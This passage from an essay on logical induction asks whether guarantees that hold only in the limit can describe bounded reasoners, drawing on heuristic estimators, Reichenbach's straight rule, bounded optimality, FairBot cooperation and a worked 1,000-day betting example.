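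A *hypothesis* is a rival strategy that recommends an option each round and promises a reward. The theory makes two demands of the agent:

- Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average, in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

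An agent that meets both demands can't ignore good advice forever. The hypothesis "take the 0.6" always yields the reward it predicts, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6, and since they can't exceed its rewards on average, it must earn at least that much on average. This guarantee and a similar one for options with unpredictable rewards also hold only in the limit, and the theory gives no time by which the agent must stop choosing badly.

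One can derive finite-time bounds for the agent that Oesterheld and colleagues construct. Every round, the agent holds an auction among hypotheses and follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, and each receives a small allowance every round. The winning bids are the agent's estimates, so their total can't exceed its total reward by more than the sum of all allowances. A hypothesis that never bids more than the reward it then collects never loses money, so once its allowances total 0.6, it can always bid 0.6.

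Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance of 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n, but their conditions also permit 1/(√n·i²). The choice makes a large difference if "take the 0.6" is tenth on the list:

| Allowance | Rounds until the tenth hypothesis can afford 0.6 | Average overestimate over 10,000 rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n·i²) | about 6 × 10^25 | 0.0016 |
| 1/(√n·i²) | about 940 | 0.033 |

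With the larger allowance, the agent earns at least 5,100 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 6,000 for someone who always takes the 0.6. This is a finite-time guarantee, but it covers only total earnings, and the agent may choose badly in any given round.

Oesterheld and colleagues don't use regret because it depends on what the other options would have paid, which can be strange. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the 0.5. Always taking the 0.5 is the best the agent can do, yet its regret grows by 0.5 every round, because the other option would supposedly have paid 1.

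They write that a theory that gives the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture "cannot exist". Even on the digits of π, their agent only has to learn to bet at even odds, and its first bets may be at any odds. It also needs a reward in every round, which a bet on an open conjecture doesn't provide.

### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often estimate one quantity without any record of past predictions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the standard estimate of the number of twin primes. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If nothing is known to connect "x is prime" with "x + 2 is prime", one can treat them as independent and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, or 2.3 million for N = 10^9. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this and similar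 connections raises the estimate by about 30%, to 3.1 million. The actual number is 3,424,506.

A *heuristic estimator* would be a program that does this in general. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess based on those arguments. Christiano and colleagues think they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. A logical inductor, by contrast, would not identify such an argument as a good one until similar arguments had made good predictions.

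This approach addresses single statements directly, but nobody has proved that its estimates are accurate. It gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. It would also give a probability of 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime, until someone pointed out that either x or x + 1 is always even. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator that has them all.

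They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because even an ideal estimator couldn't guarantee that. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse.

Later work looked for a provable property. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One way to make this precise is to require the errors to average zero over a distribution of expressions. This still allows large errors, since an estimate that is 50 too high cancels one that is 50 too low. Even so, they prove that for one natural problem about products of random variables, computing an estimator of a simple form that meets a requirement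 of this kind is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

The Alignment Research Center, which does much of this work, has since concentrated on estimating a program's average output over random inputs. The obvious method is to run the program on a random sample of inputs. The center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that, given a short explanation of the program's structure, an estimator could be as accurate in the same time without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The first version of the conjecture was trivially true, because the "explanation" could state the answer. The revised version gives the program a second input, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and requires accuracy only on average over that input. As with Kosoy's advice strings, the guarantee was trivial until it covered many targets.

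In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove a finite-time guarantee for neural networks with random weights. For wide enough networks and high enough accuracy, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 units wide, it was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate or efficient as sampling. The guarantee is for average accuracy over the random weights, so the estimate for a particular network may be far off. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of a program with special structure.

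### The feedback an open statement gives

These theories get finite bounds by comparing the predictor with a limited set of rivals, such as 1,000 experts or the programs of up to 100 bits, and by letting it learn from the answers to earlier questions. If a statement is independent of PA, PA never proves or disproves it, so the predictor never gets an answer. A forecaster that uses only PA's theorems to assign a probability to "PA is consistent" can never calculate its experts' losses on that statement, and an agent that bets on it never receives a reward. A heuristic estimator could still return a number, but no later theorem of PA would show whether that estimate was good.

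A provable statement provides only one answer, when its proof is found. A better theory can't give a computable bound on the waiting time for every such statement, because the proof that waiting times are uncomputable covers every computable method with coherent limiting prices. Finite-time guarantees are possible for narrower classes, such as statements that a calculation of known length will settle, where the bound is the day the calculation ends.

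Bounded versions of an independent statement do give prompt feedback. Suppose someone runs the machine Z, which halts only if ZFC is inconsistent, for another billion steps every day, and each morning a forecaster gives a probability that it will halt that day. The answer is known by evening, so Hedge can learn from it. If one of its 1,000 experts always predicts that Z won't halt and Z keeps running, Hedge's total loss over 10,000 days is at most 186. If Z halts on day 7,000, that expert loses 1 and the limit rises to 187, but the forecaster may have had no warning. If Z is still running after 10,000 days, the bound has covered forecasts about ten trillion steps, but it doesn't limit the error of any forecast about whether Z will ever halt.

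## Whether guarantees in the limit can describe a bounded reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues present the properties of logical inductors as desirable ones for bounded reasoners, meaning reasoners with finite time and computing power. But a bounded reasoner has to form its beliefs by some date, and the theorems don't give a date for any single statement. This suggests an argument that logical induction has nothing to do with such reasoners:

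1. A bounded reasoner has beliefs on only finitely many days.
2. The logical induction criterion permits any beliefs at all on finitely many days.
3. So the criterion rules out nothing that a bounded reasoner ever believes.
4. A standard that rules out nothing a reasoner believes can neither describe that reasoner nor guide it.

It is hard to deny that a bounded reasoner has only finitely many days, and redefining a "day" to include more computing doesn't make the number infinite. By the closure theorem, the logical induction criterion permits any beliefs on those days.

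A program can meet the logical induction criterion even if its early prices are useless. Suppose program A prices every statement at zero for 1,000 days and copies LIA from then on, while program B copies LIA for 1,000 days and then prices every statement at zero forever. Only A is a logical inductor, but if both programs stopped at the end of day 1,000, A would never have given a true statement a price above zero.

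The ordinary rules of probability also allow foolish starting points, but they exclude some beliefs on every day, whereas no finite record of beliefs can violate the logical induction criterion. For example, the rules of probability forbid assigning 0.2 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation. However, they require logical omniscience, which no finite reasoner can achieve.

### Judging the method

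A defender can accept all this and answer that the criterion applies to methods, not to lists of beliefs. We say a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can add, even though it can't show the sum of two twelve-digit numbers, because its procedure would give the right sum on a longer display. Likewise, anyone who reads program B can find the instruction to abandon LIA on day 1,001 and reject the program without waiting for that day.

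This answer shows that the criterion rules out some methods that a bounded reasoner might use, such as assigning every statement a probability of zero forever. But the criterion doesn't rule out program A, whose fault lies entirely in its first 1,000 days. Someone who reads A's code will see an excellent reason to reject it, but that reason doesn't come from the criterion.

The comparison with the calculator also fails in one respect. A calculator's procedure is correct for short numbers as well as long ones, so a general guarantee about it covers the sums people need. But logical induction's guarantees begin only after some unknown day, which a reasoner with 1,000 days may never reach.

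A stricter test could require the method to produce a logical inductor for every deductive process. This would exclude programs tailored to a single theory. Program A would still pass, because LIA works for every deductive process and the closure theorem applies in each case.

### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute about ordinary induction. David Hume had asked what justifies our conclusions about things we haven't observed. We can't justify them by saying that they have usually turned out right, because expecting this to continue is itself a conclusion about something we haven't observed. Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, compares someone who gives this justification to a crystal gazer who consults a crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works.

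Hans Reichenbach defended induction without promising that it would succeed by any particular date. His *straight rule* is to expect the long-run frequency of an event to equal its frequency so far. If a coin has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, the estimate is 0.6. If the frequency of heads has a limit, the estimates must eventually come as close to it as we like and stay that close, because that is what having a limit means. If there is no limit, no other rule can find one either. Someone who wants to know the limit therefore has nothing to lose by using the straight rule.

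But countless other rules have the same guarantee. We can add any correction to the straight rule's estimate, as long as the correction shrinks to zero in the long run. One such rule estimates 0.1 for the first million tosses, regardless of the results, and then switches to the straight rule. After 1,000 tosses, the straight rule estimates 0.6 and this rule estimates 0.1, and Reichenbach's argument supports both equally. Program A is the same kind of rival to LIA.

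Reichenbach knew about these rivals and preferred the straight rule because it was simpler. Wesley Salmon, his former student, objected that simplicity can decide between two descriptions of the same facts, but these rules make different predictions. Salmon tried to exclude some rivals by adding requirements, such as that the estimates for heads and tails add up to 1. This excludes a rule that estimates 0.1 for both, but not one that estimates 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails. Similarly, requiring an inductor's prices to be coherent every day would exclude some bad prices and leave many others. Salmon later admitted in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that Reichenbach's arguments did not persuade most other philosophers.

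According to the teaching note *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, the main problem for Reichenbach is how long "eventually" may be. John Maynard Keynes made the same complaint about economics in 1923. Other economists held that increasing the money supply raises prices proportionally in the long run, and Keynes replied that "in the long run we are all dead".

Reichenbach treated very long finite sequences as if they were infinite. Hilary Putnam examined how this affects the defence of induction in his 1951 dissertation under Reichenbach, published in 1990 as *The Meaning of the Concept of Probability in Application to Finite Sequences*. The idealization is harmless if we know how fast the sequence settles. For example, if the tosses of a coin are independent, the chance that the frequency of heads in 10,000 tosses is off by 0.02 or more is below 0.07%. But Reichenbach could not assume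 independence, which is itself a claim about unobserved tosses. For logical inductors, the obstacle is a theorem that waiting times are uncomputable.

More recently, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has rebuilt Reichenbach's defence by comparing the track records of rival prediction methods. This provides short-run guarantees, much as regret bounds do, but they again apply to totals over many predictions.

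Even if we know the long-run frequency, we may still ask why it should matter to someone who will act only once. Salmon, in *The short run* (1955), takes this problem from the philosopher Charles Peirce. A man has to draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has the reverse. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He clearly ought to choose the mostly red pack, yet Peirce held that probability has no meaning for a single draw.

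Peirce's solution was that a reasonable person cares about the whole community of reasoners, which will go on drawing without limit. This doesn't rescue a bounded reasoner that relies on the logical induction criterion, even if we treat it as one member of a mathematical community that will go on proving theorems after it is gone. Peirce's man knows what is in the packs, whereas the bounded reasoner is more like a customer in a shop that sells labeled packs and guarantees that all but finitely many of the labels are correct. The guarantee is valuable to a community that will buy packs forever, but it allows any finite number of wrong labels, so it gives a customer who buys one pack no reason to trust the label.

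### What LIA rules out in 1,000 days

LIA itself doesn't allow every belief for 1,000 days once its list of traders is fixed. For example, one trader might buy 2^n shares of the theorem "1+1=2" on each day n after the theorem is released. If this trader is 100th on the list and has found the theorem by day 100, the ceiling on its winnings rules out a price of 50 cents from day 104 on, which is the last 897 days of a 1,000-day life. If the trader is 2,000th, it joins too late to rule out any price in that time.

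We could use such ceilings to set a standard for finite records by choosing a list of traders, giving each a ceiling, and requiring that none exceed its ceiling by day 1,000. With the same trader in place 100, program A would violate this standard on day 102, because the trader would by then have gained 7 × 2^100 dollars, more than its ceiling of 6 × 2^100.

So a version of logical induction can rule out beliefs within a reasoner's finite lifetime. But which beliefs it rules out depends on the list and the ceilings, which someone has to choose. This trader also corrects only the prices of theorems that have already been proved, where the reasoner needs the least help.

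### A model that nobody has to run

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They also expect that inductors "can already serve as a drop-in replacement" for models that assume reasoners are logically omniscient, for example in game theory and economics. Both claims can be true. An economist who models investors as perfect Bayesians uses the model to prove theorems about markets and doesn't expect anyone to run it.

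Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but its approach of rewarding accurate experts and penalizing complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning, where methods that combine many predictors often work well. With a suitable choice of universal machine, Solomonoff induction also permits almost any first 1,000 predictions. If it has still guided people who design practical methods, then a standard can guide a reasoner without ruling out any of the reasoner's beliefs.

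It is less clear how much credit Solomonoff induction deserves as an ideal. Hedge uses a similar method, but its regret bound would justify using it even if Solomonoff induction were unknown. No practical algorithm derived from logical induction has a bound of this kind yet.

In the comments on the post that introduced logical induction to many mathematicians, Yuan distinguishes how human mathematicians reason from how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. Once we can answer both questions, we can compare people with the ideal. But the logical induction criterion doesn't measure how far a person is from the ideal, because every finite record of beliefs is the beginning of some logical inductor's beliefs. We would need another measure, such as how much money certain traders would have made by trading with the person up to a given date.

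The replacement also doesn't suit every model. A Bayesian model with a stated prior gives a definite probability each day, but the criterion gives none until someone has chosen an algorithm and a list of traders. It therefore suits models of what agents learn over an endless series of decisions better than models of what they do in a single auction.

Putnam wanted probabilities to be accessible, which Mercier and colleagues explain as meaning that we can use them in our reasoning. A logical inductor's daily prices are accessible in this sense, but its limiting prices, which have the good properties, are not.

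Andrew Critch, one of the inventors of logical induction, also co-wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which calls for a theory of bounded reasoning that puts upper limits on what a reasoner can achieve with given resources. Logical induction does not yet provide such limits. If a theory made working predictions, there would be no need to run machine learning experiments whose results it had already predicted.

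### The cost of thinking

Even if prices settled quickly, a bounded reasoner would still have to decide what to think about and when to stop, and logical induction doesn't address either decision.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950. In 1967, Savage asked for a version of probability theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking, and Hacking looked for a weaker Dutch book argument that a person without logical omniscience could satisfy. Logical induction comes closer to what Hacking wanted than to what Savage wanted. Its criterion limits the computing power of the bookies, but it lets the inductor use any amount of computing each day and doesn't penalize it for using more.

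In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action whose benefit must be weighed against the time it takes. Thinking for another minute is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the minute. For example, a chess player with an obvious recapture should move at once and save the time for a position where two moves look equally good.

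LIA doesn't make such choices. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is no obvious way to tell it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. They imagine a separate algorithm that directs the work and consults a partly trained inductor about which other facts are likely to be relevant. This algorithm would sometimes decide that training the inductor further was the best use of its resources. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

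In the comments on Yuan's post, the mathematician John Baez suggested learning from economists who study bounded rationality and account for the resources that reasoning uses. Nate Soares, a co-author of the 2016 paper, hoped that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He said that one of the questions that interested him was how to choose which computations to run.

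Another approach, which Russell and colleagues call bounded optimality, judges a whole program by how well it performs on a given machine and range of tasks. A machine with fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best average performance. This standard applies from the first day and excludes every program that does worse than the best.

But finding the best program may take far longer than the machine will last, and a different range of tasks may require a different program. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell us how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for any problem we might give it.

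### A bet with 1,000 days to think

Suppose a reasoner has 1,000 days in which it can buy one ticket for $30. The ticket pays $100 if a program q ever halts. The reasoner runs q and also runs a logical inductor over PA. Suppose too that its hardware can complete one of the inductor's days every calendar day, although LIA would need vastly more computing than that. On day 1,000, q is still running. The inductor prices "q halts" at 12 cents, and the price has stayed between 10 and 14 cents for 700 days.

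| Question | What the theory provides | What the reasoner needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Will the price go to $1? | Yes if q halts, but no date | A run of q, which settles the matter if q halts in time |
| Is 12 cents close to the final price? | No answer | A record of what happened with similar programs |
| Do today's prices contradict each other? | They will agree in the limit | A check of the prices that matter for this bet |
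| Is more thinking worthwhile? | No answer | The cost of computing and an estimate of what it would reveal |

A computer that executes a billion steps a second completes about 8.6 × 10^16 steps in 1,000 days, so the run settles every bet on whether q halts within that many steps. If the inductor still prices "q halts within 10^16 steps" at 15 cents, the reasoner can correct that price to zero. Even without the run, the reasoner could see that the prices are inconsistent, because this statement implies "q halts" yet is priced higher. But it couldn't tell from the inconsistency alone which price to change.

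For the steps beyond 8.6 × 10^16, the reasoner might look at other programs. Suppose researchers have studied 200 similar programs that ran for 1,000 days without halting. Six of them halted later, and the researchers proved that the other 194 never halt. This suggests a 3% chance for q. At $30 the ticket is a bad buy whether the chance is 3% or 12%. If it cost $8, it would be worth buying at 12% but not at 3%, and logical induction gives no reason to trust the inductor's 12% over the 3% from the record. The 3% is also open to doubt, because it depends on someone's judgment of which programs were similar.

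The reasoner should also have asked on day 1 how long to run q. Suppose it estimates from the record that if q is still running at the start of day d, its chance of halting that day is 1% divided by d. Together with the 3% for later halting, this means q has about a 10% chance of ever halting. The ticket is then worth only about $10, so the reasoner should buy it only if it sees q halt. It would then gain $70, assuming the seller isn't running q too.

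Running q on day d is therefore worth 70/d cents on average. If a day of computing costs 2 cents, running q is worthwhile only through day 35. Stopping then gives an expected gain of about $2.85 for about 70 cents of computing. Running q for the full 1,000 days raises the expected gain to about $5, but the computing costs nearly $19.

This is a very simple form of Russell and Wefald's principle. The numbers come from the record of other programs and the cost of computing. An inductor could in principle supply the chances, because it also prices statements such as "q halts on day 35 of its run". But the theory doesn't guarantee that those prices are accurate within the reasoner's 1,000 days.

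### Uses that don't depend on speed

Some uses of logical induction, such as proving that certain properties can occur together, don't require prices to settle by any date. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 requirements that people have proposed for good reasoning under logical uncertainty. No method can meet them all, because Gaifman's condition conflicts with computability and coherence in the limit. A logical inductor meets the first twelve. Two of these are that a program can compute the probabilities and that no efficient bookie can exploit them, and the other ten follow from those two. So a researcher who wants a practical method with these twelve properties knows that they don't contradict each other, however slow LIA is.

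*Math for AI safety* contrasts a "possibility theorem" with a "budget" in its discussion of FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ had a proof, each FairBot would eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and φ would be true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

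A realistic FairBot can search only proofs of up to k symbols. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough, but how large it must be is an open problem. With an explicit formula, a designer could choose a k that guarantees cooperation. For logical inductors, no such formula for convergence time can cover every provable statement. "Math for AI safety" calls logical induction a mathematically precise way for a bounded agent to update its confidence, but an agent with a deadline would also need to know how reliable its confidence is by then.

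The theory also remains useful for studying agents that reason about themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues argue against regret using a choice between a certain 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient and always chooses what it knows to be best. If it chooses the 0.5, it knows that the other option would pay 1, so it should have chosen that. If it chooses the other option, it knows that this pays 0, so it should have chosen the 0.5. No such agent can exist, but an agent that learns from experience can settle on the 0.5 without contradiction. A theory that doesn't assume omniscience is therefore an improvement here, even if the learning is slow.

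Coherence is also a sensible goal for a bounded reasoner, and it can improve accuracy immediately. Suppose someone gives a statement a probability of 20% and its negation 30%. Raising both by 25 points gives 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. The sum of the two squared errors then falls from 0.73 to 0.605 if the statement is true, and from 0.53 to 0.405 if it is false. Either way, the total falls by 0.125, and the person doesn't need to know anything about the statement to make the correction. This works only for contradictions that the person has noticed.

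Logical induction can't predict how confident a reasoner will be in one conjecture by a deadline, or judge whether that confidence is reasonable. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield said he expected logical induction to reveal very little about what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, which he considered one of the most interesting questions in the field. His example is the Poincaré conjecture, which characterizes the three-dimensional sphere. Experts didn't agree on whether it was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implied it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced most of them, long before Grigori Perelman proved both. The logical induction criterion permits an expert in 1990 to have had any level of confidence in the Poincaré conjecture, from 0 to 100%.

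Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another co-author of the 2016 paper, answered that logical inductors do learn from analogies. If mathematicians have some repeatable procedure for making creative leaps, presumably a polynomial-time trader can use it too, and the inductor's probabilities must then become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting in principle, but doubted that many real analogies can be written as two matching sequences of statements that a fast program can list. Even where they can, the inductor may learn the analogy too late to help with the conjecture in question.

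Corfield gives an example of a person revising their belief in one statement. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person thinks there was a 10% chance that the formula would be both wrong and able to pass this test. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the formula is right rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The theorem gives that figure immediately, but the person has to supply the 50% and the 10%.
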